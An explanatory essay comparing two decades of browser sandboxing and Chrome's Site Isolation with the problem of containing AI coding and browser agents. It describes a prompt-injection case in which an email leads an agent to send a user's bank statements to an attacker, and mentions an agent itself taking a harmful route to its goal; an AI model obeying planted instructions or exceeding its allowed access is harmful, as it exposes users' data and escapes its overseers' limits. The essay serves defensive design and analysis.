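# What Two Decades of Browser Sandboxing Predict About Containing AI Agents

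## Sandboxes, browsers and AI agents

A sandbox is an environment that limits which files, devices, networks and system functions a program can reach, so that people can run software without having to trust it. The oldest definition in *Sandbox*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, dates from 2000 and gives as its example the Java applet, a small program that a web page could load. Today most people use the sandbox in their web browser, usually without knowing it. Since about 2008, browser vendors have run web page code in restricted processes, and they later began to give each website its own process. Both measures use memory and take engineering time, and attackers have repeatedly broken through them, but vendors have kept them.

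Companies that build AI agents now have a problem that looks similar. An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by running commands, calling tools or operating a browser. Containment means limiting what the agent can do, with the limits enforced outside the model. Whether the browser vendors' history helps predict what AI developers will do depends on why the vendors acted as they did and how similar the two problems are.

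### One page, two websites

A news page might show an article from the newspaper's server alongside an advertisement from another company's server. The advertisement sits in an iframe, which is a web page embedded inside another. It can carry code that the browser will run, even though the reader came for the article.

Getting hostile code in front of people this way is cheap. Barth, Jackson and Reis, in *The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser* (2008), priced a domain name, a valid security certificate and a machine to serve the page at about $5. They also reported attracting a quarter of a million users for about $50 in an earlier study.

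When a program starts, the operating system creates a process for it and gives the process a private piece of memory, according to Chrome for Developers' *CPU, GPU, Memory, and multi-process architecture*. An application can start several processes. Because each has its own memory, they exchange data by sending messages through the operating system (inter-process communication, or IPC). The operating system also controls each process's privileges, such as which files it may open. Process isolation means running code in separate processes so that one process cannot read or change another's memory.

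Google's Chrome uses both memory separation and privileges. Its trusted browser process handles files, the network and user data, while its low-privilege renderer processes interpret the code of web pages and draw them. To load the news page, the browser process fetches the data and passes it to a renderer process. When the page requests the advertisement, the browser process uses the address of the advertisement's frame to identify its website and assigns the frame to a different renderer process. The newspaper's process then holds a stand-in object for the advertisement, called a proxy (Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov, *Site Isolation*, 2019). If a script on the news page sends the advertisement a message, which web rules allow, the message goes from the proxy through the browser process to the advertisement's process.

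If the advertisement exploits a bug and takes complete control of its renderer process, the sandbox around that process should still stop it from opening the reader's documents or installing malware. The separate memory should stop it from reading the reader's newspaper account, because that data was never in its process. The attacker can also send the browser process a forged message requesting the newspaper's cookies (the small files that keep a reader logged in), but the browser process checks which website the sender belongs to and refuses. Chromium's *Process Model and Site Isolation*, a design document from the open-source project behind Chrome, calls these "jail" checks.

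A sandbox escape happens when a program gains access that its sandbox was meant to deny. It would be an escape, for example, if the advertisement's code read the reader's documents folder.

For its first decade, Chrome did not reliably separate the two websites in this way. The article and the advertisement could share a renderer process, and the same-origin policy kept them apart. This browser rule stops code from one web origin (the scheme, host and port of an address) from reading another origin's data. According to W3C's *Same Origin Policy*, the rule is meant to let people visit untrusted websites without those websites interfering with their sessions on honest ones. Broadly, one origin may send information to another but may not read information back. This works well until an attacker controls the process that enforces the policy, because the attacker can then change the code that checks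 the rule.

The newer design, Site Isolation, allows each renderer process to hold documents from only one site. A site is a scheme plus a registered domain, so https://foo.example.com:8080 belongs to the site https://example.com. Chromium's *Site Isolation* explains why the boundary is coarser than the origin: some existing pages change their origin while running to communicate across subdomains. Reis and colleagues put the share at up to 13.4% of page loads. Isolating by origin would have been safer, but it would have broken those pages.

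Neither design also protects a page from a script that its publisher loads directly into it. If a newspaper includes an advertiser's script without a frame, the script runs as part of the newspaper's page and in the same process, so no process boundary separates them.

### The agent loop

An agent consists of a model and an ordinary program around it, often called a harness. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the two interact in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Say a user wants a diagram added to a project's README file. The harness assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the working folder and the user's request, then sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, such as a command that prints the README. If it returns a tool call, the harness runs the command, appends the output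 to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. The cycle repeats until the model returns a message with no tool call. One request can take hundreds of tool calls.

The model only produces text. The harness, or a tool it calls, acts on that text to change files and move data, so a developer can place a limit there that does not depend on the model following instructions. Codex describes the sandbox in the prompt and uses it to restrict commands. The sandbox covers only the command tool that Codex supplies, so an agent described as sandboxed can still use tools that run outside the sandbox. Bolin notes that tools the user connects from elsewhere must enforce their own guardrails.

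The loop puts the developer's instructions, the user's request, and whatever the tools brought back from files, emails and web pages written by other people into the same prompt. Prompt injection is text placed in an agent's input that makes it follow someone else's instructions. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to answer the night's emails. One of the emails contains text that leads the agent to find the user's bank statements and send them to the attacker.

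Prompt injection resembles an older software flaw, SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form on a web page and the database runs them. Programmers learned to prevent this by passing the form's contents separately, so that the database always treats them as data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models offer no equivalent. A model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, and nothing in that operation marks some of the text as commands and the rest as data. Training can make a model better at ignoring planted instructions, but he doubts that it can ever solve the problem completely. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning that it has real privileges and an outsider can manipulate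 it into misusing them. He advises putting the effort into fixed safeguards outside the model that constrain what the system can do.

This argument is based on how models work, not on data about how often attacks succeed. In November 2025 OpenAI also described resistance to such attacks as an open problem, but said it had not yet seen attackers adopt the technique on a significant scale.

Egress control, one safeguard of the kind David C has in mind, restricts which outside network destinations a sandboxed program may contact. It would block the agent in the email example from uploading the bank statements to a stranger's server. The agent could still attach them to an email, because it needs access to the mail service to answer email. A virtual machine, a heavier measure, is a simulated computer with its own operating-system kernel (the core that controls memory and devices). A program called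 a hypervisor separates it from the real machine. Anthropic documents options for its coding agent Claude Code ranging from a light sandbox around each command to a fully separate virtual machine.

### Strangers and invited guests

A browser confines code from strangers. An advertisement on a news page has no legitimate use for the reader's tax documents, so a sandbox that hides them removes almost no useful function from the web. There are exceptions, such as web-based email, which has to be able to upload attachments, and Barth and colleagues had to design for that.

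Users give a coding agent access to files, accounts and a command line because it is not much use without them. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) sorts the resulting risks by whether the user misdirects the agent, an attacker does, or the model itself takes a harmful route to the goal. Browser designers were mostly concerned with attackers. If an AI developer copied their sandbox exactly and treated the agent as untrusted, the agent would be secure but would lack the access that people buy it for.

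Despite this, the comparison still holds in a weaker form. A boundary outside the program works regardless of why the program misbehaves. Anthropic gives the example of passwords and keys that never enter the sandbox, which the agent cannot leak no matter who or what led it to try. Deciding what to leave outside the sandbox carries over less easily from browsers to agents.

### What the browser record would have to show

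Browser vendors adopted containment and kept it. We can use this to predict what AI developers will do only if we know which conditions led vendors to do so and whether those conditions also hold for companies that run agents. The conditions must also explain the cases where a vendor did less or gave up. Each condition missing for companies that run agents weakens the reason to expect the same outcome.

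The economic conditions concern who bears the costs of a boundary and who benefits from it. Site Isolation uses about 9–13% more memory on users' devices, by the measurements of Reis and colleagues, and the vendor pays the engineers who build it. Users benefit, as do newspapers and banks, because their customers' accounts are harder to steal. It looks doubtful, on phones at least, that vendors pay for this work because users would otherwise switch to a safer browser. The CMA's *Mobile Browsers and Cloud Gaming* (2025), the final decision of an investigation by Britain's competition regulator, includes a survey in which only 16% of UK users had downloaded a browser other than the one that came with their phone. It also found that many people do not readily understand what a browser is. Vendors probably had some other reason to keep funding the work.

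The engineering conditions concern whether anyone can draw a boundary that leaves the product useful. Barth and colleagues wrote that a browser is only as useful as the websites it can display, and they treated compatibility with the existing web as a fixed requirement. The need for compatibility also led to the choice of sites over origins. Similarly, an agent must still be able to finish its work.

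Browsers and agents may also differ in whether failures become known and get fixed. Anyone can download a browser and attack it. Researchers who find a flaw commonly use coordinated disclosure, which means reporting it privately to the vendor and publishing it after a fix or an agreed deadline. Chromium publishes counts of potentially exploitable bugs in its renderer components, 10 in version 69 and 15 in version 73, and uses them to argue that sandboxes must be designed on the assumption that the renderer will be compromised. With agents, outsiders may have no access to the system that failed, or they may report a flaw, such as a new way to phrase a prompt injection, that has no complete fix.

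These conditions can hold for one kind of agent and fail for another, so the test needs three settings, kept apart.

- **Agents sold to customers.** Codex and Claude Code can run on the customer's own machine. The developer designs the boundary, the customer can often loosen it, and the customer's files are at stake. Outside researchers can get hold of the product.
- **Agents built into browsers.** These read pages written by strangers and can act on other websites where the user is logged in. In its Atlas browser OpenAI offers a logged-out mode for tasks that don't need the user's accounts.
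- **Agents inside a developer's own research systems.** Here the developer builds the boundary, uses the agent and owns much of what it could damage, and outsiders normally see none of it. The access can be considerable. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that a year earlier it would have rejected out of hand giving Claude enough access to take down an internal service, and that such access was now routine.

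### A sample of three

The browser record spans two decades but few vendors. A browser engine is the software that turns a page's code into something a person can see and use. CMA's *Glossary of Terms* lists three main ones: Apple's WebKit, Google's Blink and Mozilla's Gecko. Three vendors in one industry are too few to show which of several conditions mattered, particularly if all the conditions held for all three.

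The three cases are also not independent. Google pays Apple a significant share of the search advertising revenue it earns from Safari and Chrome on iPhones, and the CMA found that this greatly weakens the two companies' incentive to compete with each other. As of March 2025, Apple also required every browser on UK iPhones to use WebKit, so its engineers' security decisions bound its rivals too. According to Chromium, Chrome on the iPhone lacks Site Isolation because WebKit does not support it. The written record is also narrow. Charles Reis co-wrote both the 2008 paper on Chrome's sandbox and the 2019 paper on Site Isolation, and he and his co-authors were evaluating work they had done at Google.

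Comparisons within a single vendor provide a little evidence of how resource demands limit isolation. Chrome isolates every site on desktop computers. On Android phones with about 2 GB of memory or more, it isolates only some sites, chiefly those where people log in, and on phones with less memory it isolates none. Google makes the browser in each case and hostile pages can reach all of these devices, so the difference is informative in a way that a comparison of Google with Apple could not be. The Chromium project attributes it to the phones' limited resources.

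## Chrome's sandbox of 2008

Until 2008 the main browsers handled almost everything in one process, including saved passwords, network connections and the code of every open page. Barth and colleagues trace this design back to NCSA Mosaic, a browser from 1993. Chromium Blog's *Multi-process Architecture* (2008) explains that the design made sense when pages contained little code, because a single process kept memory use low. By 2008 some pages, such as Gmail, were whole applications, and browser engines, also called rendering engines, had grown very large, with about a million lines of code in Chrome's.

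One bug in that code could do a lot of damage. If the image decoder mishandled malformed pictures, a page that contained one by accident might crash the browser and close every open tab. An attacker who built such a picture carefully might be able to run their own instructions inside the browser of anyone who visited the page. Firefox 3 and Safari 3.1 typically ran with all the privileges of the person logged in, so those instructions could open that person's tax return or install a program that kept running after the browser closed.

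### Protected Mode

Microsoft had already tried to limit this damage with Protected Mode, a feature of Internet Explorer 7 that worked on Windows Vista but never on Windows XP. Microsoft released Vista to businesses on 30 November 2006 (Microsoft, 2006) and announced the consumer release for 30 January 2007 (Microsoft, 2007). *Vista Boosts IE 7 Security Features* (Rapoza, 2006) compared the XP and Vista versions of the browser several weeks after Internet Explorer 7 came out.

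Vista gave every process and file an integrity level: low, medium, high or system. A process could write only to files at its own level or below. Most files were at medium and Protected Mode ran Internet Explorer 7 at low, so a hijacked browser could not, for example, add malware to the programs that start with Windows. Friedman's *Protected Mode in Vista IE7* describes two helper processes with more privileges, one for jobs such as saving a file to the user's folders and the other for installing software. The second always asked the user first.

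Integrity levels did not stop the browser from reading the user's documents, so an attacker who took it over could still copy them and send them away. Protected Mode also turned off in several situations listed in Udupa's *Protected Mode for IE7 in Windows Vista*, including when the user visited a site on their trusted list or ran the browser as an administrator. If a program stopped working under Protected Mode, the quick fix in Microsoft's *Application Compatibility* was to add the site to that trusted list.

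Microsoft's *PsExec, User Account Control and Security Boundaries*, a post from February 2007, acknowledged these gaps. It said Protected Mode was not a "security boundary", so Microsoft would not count a way through it as a security bug. The post attributed the gaps to compatibility and ease of use. Toolbars and other add-ons ran inside the browser's process and were built to write anywhere, and Microsoft had built a layer of software to redirect their writes to harmless copies. Later that year, Microsoft's *Malware isolation and security boundaries* said the benefits of any new boundary in Windows had to far outweigh the harm from broken applications. It noted that other companies could break things because their customers might accept the disruption.

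### How Chrome divided the work

Google released the first beta of Chrome in more than 100 countries on 2 September 2008, according to the launch post, *A fresh take on the browser* (Pichai and Upson, 2008). It ran only on Windows.

Chrome's 2008 sandbox already separated low-privilege renderer processes from a trusted browser process, which Barth and colleagues call the browser kernel. The browser process ran with the user's full privileges, so it avoided interpreting web content where it could. A renderer process decoded even a website's icon and sent back plain pixels for the browser process to copy into the tab. However, the browser process did read the headers of web responses and decompress their contents, because moving that work would have made the browser slower and more complicated.

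A renderer process has to request anything it needs from outside its sandbox. To load a picture from the web, it sends the picture's address to the browser process, which checks the address, fetches the data and passes it back. Any renderer process may request ordinary web addresses. If one requests an address on the user's disk, the browser process normally refuses. When the user opens a local page, Chrome displays it in a separate renderer process.

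Uploads, such as email attachments, are harder. When the user clicks the upload button, the browser process opens a file picker and records the choice. The renderer process can then upload only that file. Choosing the file counts as permission, so the user never sees a security question. The permission is a little too broad because it covers every page in that renderer process until the process ends. For downloads, the browser process writes to a designated folder and rejects certain file names that Windows treats specially.

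The browser process receives keystrokes first and forwards only those meant for the page. The renderer process draws into an off-screen image, which the browser process copies into the page area of the window. This should stop a hijacked page from painting a false address over the real one. The first beta didn't fully prevent this, because the function for drawing drop-down menus could draw anywhere on the screen.

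### The Windows restrictions

These checks would not help if a hijacked renderer process could open files by calling Windows directly. Chrome used three Windows features to prevent that, described in the Chromium Blog's *A new approach to browser security* (2008).

- **A restricted token.** Every Windows process carries an access token, a sort of identity card, and Windows compares it with the list of users who may open a given file. Chrome strips the renderer's token of its privileges and groups. It then adds a second identity that has no permissions to anything, and Windows grants access only if both identities pass. Almost every request therefore fails.
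- **A job object.** Some resources, such as windows and the clipboard, have no access list to check. A job object is a set of limits on a group of processes, and Chrome uses it to block the clipboard, other programs' windows and the creation of new processes.
- **A separate desktop.** Chrome runs the renderer process on an invisible desktop, where it can't watch the screen or record what the user types into other programs.

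The restrictions had gaps. USB sticks often used the FAT32 file system, which has no access control lists, so a hijacked renderer process could read and change everything on them. Some other companies' programs mistakenly left their files open to everyone. A flaw in Windows itself could also defeat all of the restrictions.

Chrome's sandbox used existing techniques. On the day of the release, a security engineer writing for Microsoft (2008) recognised all three from blog posts that his colleague David LeBlanc had published in July 2007. Chrome's designers told him they hadn't seen the posts. The sandbox also worked on Windows XP, unlike Protected Mode. Reis, Barth and Pizano wrote in *Browser Security* (2009) that the team had picked these techniques because they were mature and protected files from both reading and writing.

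The harder job was getting an existing rendering engine to work inside the sandbox. Chrome used WebKit, the engine also used in Apple's Safari, which loaded fonts directly from a system folder that the sandbox blocked. The team worked around this by having the browser process load the font. Windows then keeps a copy in a shared memory cache, and the renderer process reads it from there.

### Testing the design against old flaws

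Barth and colleagues assumed an attacker who runs a website, can get the user to visit it and knows of a browser flaw that the vendor has not yet fixed. The sandbox was meant to stop this attacker from installing lasting malware, recording keystrokes in other programs or stealing files. Their threat model excluded phishing, attacks on a company's internal web servers and flaws in websites themselves.

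To estimate how much the design would help, they collected the 129 security flaws that the makers of Internet Explorer, Firefox and Safari had patched between July 2007 and July 2008. For each one they worked out which part of Chrome would have contained it. The rendering engine would have held 87, or 67%. They then looked at the 54 most serious flaws, those that let an attacker run any code they liked:

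| Where the flaw would have been in Chrome | Number of the 54 |
|---|---|
| Rendering engine, inside the sandbox | 38 (70%) |
| Browser process | 11 (20%) |
| Could not classify | 5 (9%) |

Of the 11 vulnerabilities in the browser process, 8 came from passing unchecked input to the operating system. More sandboxing would hardly have helped, since the browser has to pass input to the operating system at some point. The researchers concluded that they had put the sandbox boundary in about the right place.

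The 70% figure is a reasonable estimate of where the danger lay, but it is generous as a measure of how much danger the sandbox removed, because it assumes that the sandbox holds. Four of the five unclassified flaws involved ActiveX, Microsoft's plug-in technology, and the count seems to leave out flaws in plug-ins such as Flash, which other companies patched. The count was also imprecise because a single Firefox entry could stand for 20 or 30 separate bugs. Barth and colleagues called such counts an imperfect measure.

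Chrome's developers also had one real test of the sandbox. After building it, but before the beta, they learned that their XML parser could be made to fetch other files and paste them into an attacker's page. When they tried the attack, the browser process blocked access to a file on the disk but fetched pages from other websites, as the design allowed.

### Keeping the web working

Several research browsers of the period had stricter designs than Chrome's. OP gave every page its own protected area, but it did not support uploads, downloads or scripts that work across frames, so Gmail would not have run in it. Tahoma put each site in a virtual machine and required the site's owner to publish a file describing what belonged to the site.

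Chrome's designers, by contrast, required websites to work as they would without the sandbox. They ran 10,115 compatibility tests from the WebKit project. Chrome passed 99% of them, and the designers attributed the failures to unfinished details rather than the architecture. They also visited the 500 most popular websites by hand and fixed the problems they found. Using WebKit also helped because website owners did not have to test their pages against a new engine.

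Compatibility also explains the two big omissions. Plug-ins such as Flash Player ran outside the sandbox with the user's full privileges. Flash needed the camera and microphone for some websites, and it wrote to the disk to update itself. Chrome had an experimental option to sandbox plug-ins, but it could make them unstable. An attacker who knew of a flaw in Flash could install malware on a Chrome user's computer without exploiting the rendering engine.

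The sandbox also did not protect one website from another, a protection Chrome gained only with Site Isolation. Chrome usually gave different sites different processes, but it made exceptions for embedded frames and many ordinary links, and it began reusing processes once there were about 20. An attacker who took over any renderer process could obtain the user's cookies for every website and the passwords saved in the browser.

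### Why Google shipped it

Chromium Blog's post of 11 September 2008 gave robustness, responsiveness and security, in that order, as the reasons for using separate processes. Chromium's design document, *Multi-process Architecture*, also begins with browsers that crash, and describes sandboxing as an "opportunity" that comes with this design. Google's launch announcement, reproduced in CreativePro's *Google Chrome*, promised stability and security, and gave the example of a crashed tab that leaves the others working.

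Splitting Chrome into separate processes made it much more responsive. Reis and Gribble (2009), in *Isolating Web Programs in Modern Browser Architectures*, ran Chrome on the same computer with everything in one process and then with separate processes. They right-clicked on a blank page while five popular websites loaded in other tabs, and timed how long the menu took to appear. It took 1,408 milliseconds on average with one process and 6 with separate processes. When Gmail was loading instead, the delays were 3,307 and 6 milliseconds. A deliberate crash in the rendering engine took down the whole single-process browser, but only one renderer process in the multi-process version.

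The main drawback was memory use. A popular page needed 10.6 MB on average, up from 3.9 MB, so a computer with 1 GB to spare could hold about 96 such pages instead of 263. Users noticed, and within three weeks of the launch, Chromium Blog's *Google Chrome Memory Usage* (2008) responded to their measurements and explained that some counted shared memory twice.

Chrome would have used most of the extra memory for separate processes even if nobody had cared about security, because those processes kept a crash or a slow page from affecting the rest of the browser. Once Chrome had them, restricting them mostly took engineering time. The 2008 sandbox is therefore good evidence that a vendor will adopt containment when it comes with benefits users can feel, but much weaker evidence about whether a vendor will accept the overhead of containment for security alone.

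Security was not an afterthought, though. Google had bought GreenBorder, a browser sandboxing specialist, 15 months before the launch, according to Virus Bulletin's *Google shows off in-house browser beta* (2008). It is unclear whether any of GreenBorder's technology ended up in Chrome. Reis and Gribble write that security was not their main focus, but they are describing the scope of their paper, and Reis had already co-written the paper on the sandbox.

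Another explanation is that Chrome had no existing users and did not yet support extensions that a sandbox could break, while its rivals had old browsers to convert. This is an interpretation, not one of the three reasons given on the Chromium Blog. Google did not start entirely fresh, since Chrome used WebKit, which was old code.

Internet Explorer 8, which Microsoft was testing in the same year, offers a rough comparison. It also ran tabs in separate processes, for reliability, performance and scalability, so an old codebase evidently did not rule out that design. But Microsoft kept Protected Mode as it was in Internet Explorer 7, so a hijacked tab could still read the user's files. A likely reason is that Microsoft had to keep add-ons working, although the two companies differed in other ways. Google, for instance, made Gmail and was probably unhappy that browsers froze for three seconds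 while loading it.

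## Chrome's Site Isolation

The 2008 sandbox protected the user's files from a hostile page, but not the user's accounts on other websites. This gap became more serious as people kept more private data online. According to Reis and colleagues, attackers also increasingly targeted the rendering engine to steal data from other sites, because the easiest old targets, such as Java applets and Flash, were disappearing from the web. Chrome then allowed pages from different sites to share a process, and an attacker could cause this by embedding a user's webmail in a frame or opening it in a pop-up.

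Site Isolation closed most of this gap on desktop computers in 2018. Unlike the 2008 sandbox, it gave users almost no benefit they could notice, so it is a better test of whether a vendor will accept the drawbacks of containment for security alone.

### An attacker who lies and an attacker who reads

Reis and colleagues designed Site Isolation to defend against two kinds of attacker. The first exploits a bug in the rendering engine to take over the renderer process, or at least to bypass its security checks. This attacker can read everything in the process's memory and send forged messages to the browser process. The second can read the renderer process's memory but can't forge messages.

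The attacker who can only read memory is weaker but harder to stop. Google can fix a bug in the rendering engine once someone reports it, but reading memory may not require a browser bug. Some methods exploit the way processors work, and processor makers are unlikely to abandon designs that make their chips fast.

Keeping other sites' data out of a process is enough to stop an attacker who can only read its memory. Chrome does this by giving each site's documents their own process and filtering the data that arrives from the network. An attacker who can also send false requests could ask for the missing data, so the browser process must check every request. These defenses rely on the operating system to keep processes apart. Reis and colleagues left it to processor and operating system makers to stop attacks that read the memory of another process or of the operating system.

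### One page in five processes

Suppose a news page contains an advertisement, a video player, a map and a comment box, each in a frame from a different company's site. Chrome used to load the whole page in one renderer process. With Site Isolation, it uses five, one for the news page and one for each frame, because no process may hold documents from more than one site.

The number of processes depends on the number of sites, not frames. A second advertisement from the same site would have to run in the first one's process, because the web allows frames from the same site to read and change each other directly, which requires shared memory.

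Splitting up a page was the largest part of the work. Rendering engines were older than multi-process browsers and were written for pages whose frames were all in one process. For example, Chrome used to search a page for a word by going through its frames one after another. Now the browser process has to collect results from several renderer processes. It must not reveal to the advertisement whether the word appears in the comment box, and the search still has to work if one of the renderer processes crashes.

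Drawing the page raised a similar problem. Each renderer process draws only its own frames, and a separate process combines them, so that the advertisement's process can't read the rest of the page. The back button was also awkward, because a tab's history can include half-completed forms from several sites, and each process may receive only its own site's part. Reis and colleagues list about 30 more features they had to change, including printing, spellcheck, zoom and support for screen readers.

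The project took five years. About 350 people contributed some 4,000 commits (recorded sets of code changes), which added or changed about 450,000 lines in 9,000 files. For comparison, Chrome's whole rendering engine had about a million lines in 2008. Twenty people made 72% of the commits, but they had to change code that hundreds of others maintained.

Before Site Isolation, the research browsers Gazelle, OP2 and IBOS had put frames from different origins in separate processes, but none could handle the entire web. Much of Google's effort went into making this approach work on the pages people visit.

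### Filtering data from other sites

Separate processes for documents are not enough, because a page can also load images and scripts from other sites. A hostile page could include an image tag whose address points to the bank's list of the user's recent payments. The browser can't display the list as an image, but it has already loaded the list into the memory of the attacker's renderer process.

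Chrome can't block everything from other sites, because ordinary pages depend on their images and scripts. Its filter, Cross-Origin Read Blocking, therefore withholds only HTML, XML and JSON, which sites use for documents and data. Servers label each file with its format, but the labels are often wrong, and many servers label scripts as HTML. Relying on the labels alone would have blocked 20% of responses.

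Chrome therefore also checks the beginning of the file. It blocks a file labelled as HTML if the file starts like an HTML document, but lets it through if it starts with script code. With this second test, the filter blocks less than 1% of responses, and most of those blocks don't change how the page behaves.

When the test is inconclusive, Chrome lets the file through to keep pages working, at the risk of exposing data. A site can strengthen its protection by sending a header that tells browsers to trust its labels. The filter doesn't cover images, video or scripts, so a private photo can still end up in an attacker's process. Röttger and Janc (2021), two security engineers at Google, wrote that browser defences in general, including Firefox's version of site isolation, can still leave some data exposed, and urged website developers to add their own protections.

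### Checking the renderer's requests

Besides cookies, the browser process's "jail" checks cover saved passwords, stored data and permissions such as microphone access. A properly working renderer process has its own checks and shouldn't request another site's data. If it does, the browser process can treat the request as a sign that the renderer has been taken over, and shut it down.

These checks came later than the rest of Site Isolation. The version that Google released to desktop users in 2018 defended against attackers who could only read memory. Chrome 77 added protection against a fully compromised renderer process, according to Chromium's *Recent Site Isolation improvements* (2019).

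Browser extensions were one obstacle to Site Isolation. An extension can insert a script into a web page, and the script runs in that page's renderer process. Chrome had allowed these scripts to request data from other sites, but the browser process couldn't distinguish their requests from an attacker's. Google told extension authors to send the requests from the extension's own process instead, and the share of Chrome users affected by the old behaviour fell from 14% to 2%. An extension with permission to read every site can still carry data from one to another, and so can an AI agent that works across several sites for its user.

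### Spectre

In January 2018 Project Zero, a Google team that looks for security flaws, disclosed two related attacks called Spectre and Meltdown. Both exploit speculative execution, which *Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Horn et al., 2018) describes as a way for processors to gain speed by guessing what a program will do next. The processor saves time if the guess is right, and discards the results and goes back if it is wrong. Chip designers had assumed this was safe because discarding the results leaves the program's state as if the wrong guess had never happened.

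The discarded work does leave a trace, however. It can change what is in the processor's cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data. Imagine that a script on a hostile page has a list of ten items. The browser's JavaScript engine checks every request against the length of the list, so the script can't simply ask for item 5,000. It can do the following instead:

1. The script requests valid items many times, until the processor predicts that the check will pass.
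2. It then requests item 5,000, which would lie in memory that holds another site's data. The processor guesses that the request is valid and reads a bit of that data.
3. Still guessing, the processor uses the bit to choose which of two places in the script's own memory to load.
4. The check fails and the processor discards its work, but the place it loaded stays in the cache.
5. The script times how long it takes to read each place. The faster one reveals whether the bit was 0 or 1.

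By repeating these steps, the script can read all of its process's memory. Mcilroy, Sevcik and colleagues built working attacks while developing defences for V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine (*Spectre is here to stay*, 2019). Their JavaScript version read more than 10 bytes per second, even with an imprecise clock. At that speed, an attacker who knew where to look could copy a 30-character login cookie in about three seconds.

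This undermined the software checks that Chrome had used since 2008 to separate sites that shared a process, because the processor could run past those checks.

### Why slower clocks were not enough

Browser vendors first tried to make the timing step harder. On 5 January 2018 Chrome disabled SharedArrayBuffer, according to Chromium's *Mitigating Side-Channel Attacks*. SharedArrayBuffer lets several parts of a web application work on the same memory at once. An attacker can build a very precise clock by having one part count continuously while another reads the count. Most major browsers also made their ordinary clocks coarser, with steps of 20 microseconds or one millisecond.

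Web pages have many other ways to measure time, though, and Chromium's *Post-Spectre Threat Model Re-Think* notes that even listing them all is difficult. An attacker can also amplify the difference between a fast and a slow read until a coarse clock can detect it. Mcilroy and colleagues showed with a mathematical model that this can work at any clock resolution. The restrictions also hurt legitimate applications such as AutoCAD, which had relied on SharedArrayBuffer.

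The V8 developers also changed their compiler, the part of the engine that turns JavaScript into processor instructions. The simplest change was to add an instruction at every branch that makes the processor wait instead of guessing. On a JavaScript speed test called Octane, this made programs take 2.8 times as long. A faster defence forced invalid list positions to zero even during a wrong guess, and slowed programs by 10%. A broader version slowed them by 19%. Chrome shipped some of these defences in versions 64 to 67.

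None of these defences was complete. Spectre variant 4 exploits the processor's prediction that a read does not depend on a recent write, so the program briefly works with an out-of-date value. "Variant 4 defeats everything we could think of," Mcilroy and colleagues wrote. Protecting one part of the compiler against it would have required a complete redesign of the stage that produces machine code. The browser's millions of lines of C++ would have needed protection as well. The defences were also easy to break by accident. An engineer trying to make V8 faster once removed some of them without realising it.

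Engineers who had written the compiler defences themselves concluded that Chrome should assume a hostile script can read its whole process, and should keep other sites' data in a different process. Their work on those defences makes it unlikely that they were just promoting Site Isolation.

Site Isolation also allowed Google to reverse some earlier defences. Google (2021) reported that the compiler defences had been off on desktop since Chrome 70. V8's *Untrusted code mitigations* reports that they slowed heavy computation by up to 15%, but had a negligible effect on more typical workloads. Chrome also restored SharedArrayBuffer on desktop, but from Chrome 92 it limited the feature to pages whose outside content has agreed to share a process with them. Google let sites that needed more time apply for an exemption (Google's *SharedArrayBuffer updates in Android Chrome 88 and Desktop Chrome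 92*).

By 2018, Google's alternative to Site Isolation was a browser that ran some programs more slowly, lacked a feature that developers used and still leaked data.

### The desktop rollout

Google introduced Site Isolation gradually. Chrome 56 used the new frame processes only to keep web pages out of browser extensions' processes, which affected about 1% of page loads. In December 2017, Chrome 63 let companies turn on isolation for their staff, for all sites or for ones they chose. Those companies reported at least 24 early problems.

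Chrome 67, released in May 2018, brought Site Isolation to ordinary desktop users. Google's *Mitigating Spectre with Site Isolation in Chrome* (2018) reports that the feature was on for 99% of them by July and off for the other 1% so the company could monitor performance. That 1% has since received it too.

The launch caused few problems for websites. Reis and colleagues received around 20 reports of bugs in the implementation and fixed most of them. Some pages broke because they resized a frame and immediately sent it a message, which could arrive before the frame's size had updated. Google explained to developers how to fix those pages instead of restoring the old behaviour.

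It is hard to say how much of this Google would have done without Spectre. The project began about five years before the launch, and its engineers held a summit on it in January 2015, so Google was working on it well before Spectre because of ordinary bugs in the rendering engine. The December 2017 release is weaker evidence that Google would have acted without Spectre, since Google's own researchers found Spectre and some people at the company knew about it before the public did.

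Chromium's *Site Isolation Design Document* also describes a lower-overhead option the team investigated, isolating only the sites where people were likely to log in. Reis and colleagues say the team accepted the extra memory use because attacks like Spectre were severe and the other defences were weak. Without Spectre, Google might well have launched Site Isolation later or isolated fewer sites, though it would be too strong to call Spectre the sole cause.

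### What it cost users

To measure Site Isolation's overhead, Reis and colleagues compared equal-sized groups of Chrome users with and without it. For two weeks starting 1 October 2018, they collected data from people who used Chrome 69 on Windows desktops and laptops and had usage reporting turned on, which is the default.

| Measure | Without Site Isolation | With Site Isolation |
|---|---|---|
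| Renderer processes, median | 4.4 | 6.2 |
| Renderer processes, 99th percentile | 35.0 | 52.7 |
| Total browser memory, median | 610 MB | 685 MB |
| Total browser memory, 99th percentile | 5,777 MB | 6,274 MB |
| Memory per renderer process, median | 87.2 MB | 42.3 MB |
| Time until a page first shows content, 25th percentile | 457 ms | 467 ms |
| The same, after pressing back or forward, 25th percentile | 177 ms | 227 ms |

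The number of processes rose by over 40% at the median and about 50% at the 99th percentile, but total memory rose by only 12% and 9%. The main reason is that Site Isolation divided the same pages among more processes, so the typical renderer process used about half as much memory as before. The researchers also checked whether people in the isolated group had browsed less, but page loads did not differ significantly, and the number of open tabs fell by at most 1.5%.

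Chrome also limits how many processes it creates. If a page embeds a frame from a site that is already open in another tab, the frame can use the existing process. Reis and colleagues estimated that without any sharing, the 99th percentile would have been as high as 79.7 processes instead of 52.7. But sharing also means that a slow or crashing frame can affect other frames from its site.

Pages took at most 2.25% longer to show their first text or image, even though the share of page loads that required a change of process rose from under 6% to 56%. Chrome hides much of the delay by starting the new process while it waits for the network. It also keeps a spare process ready. Going back or forward slowed down more, because those pages often load from the computer's own cache, so there is no network wait during which Chrome can start the process.

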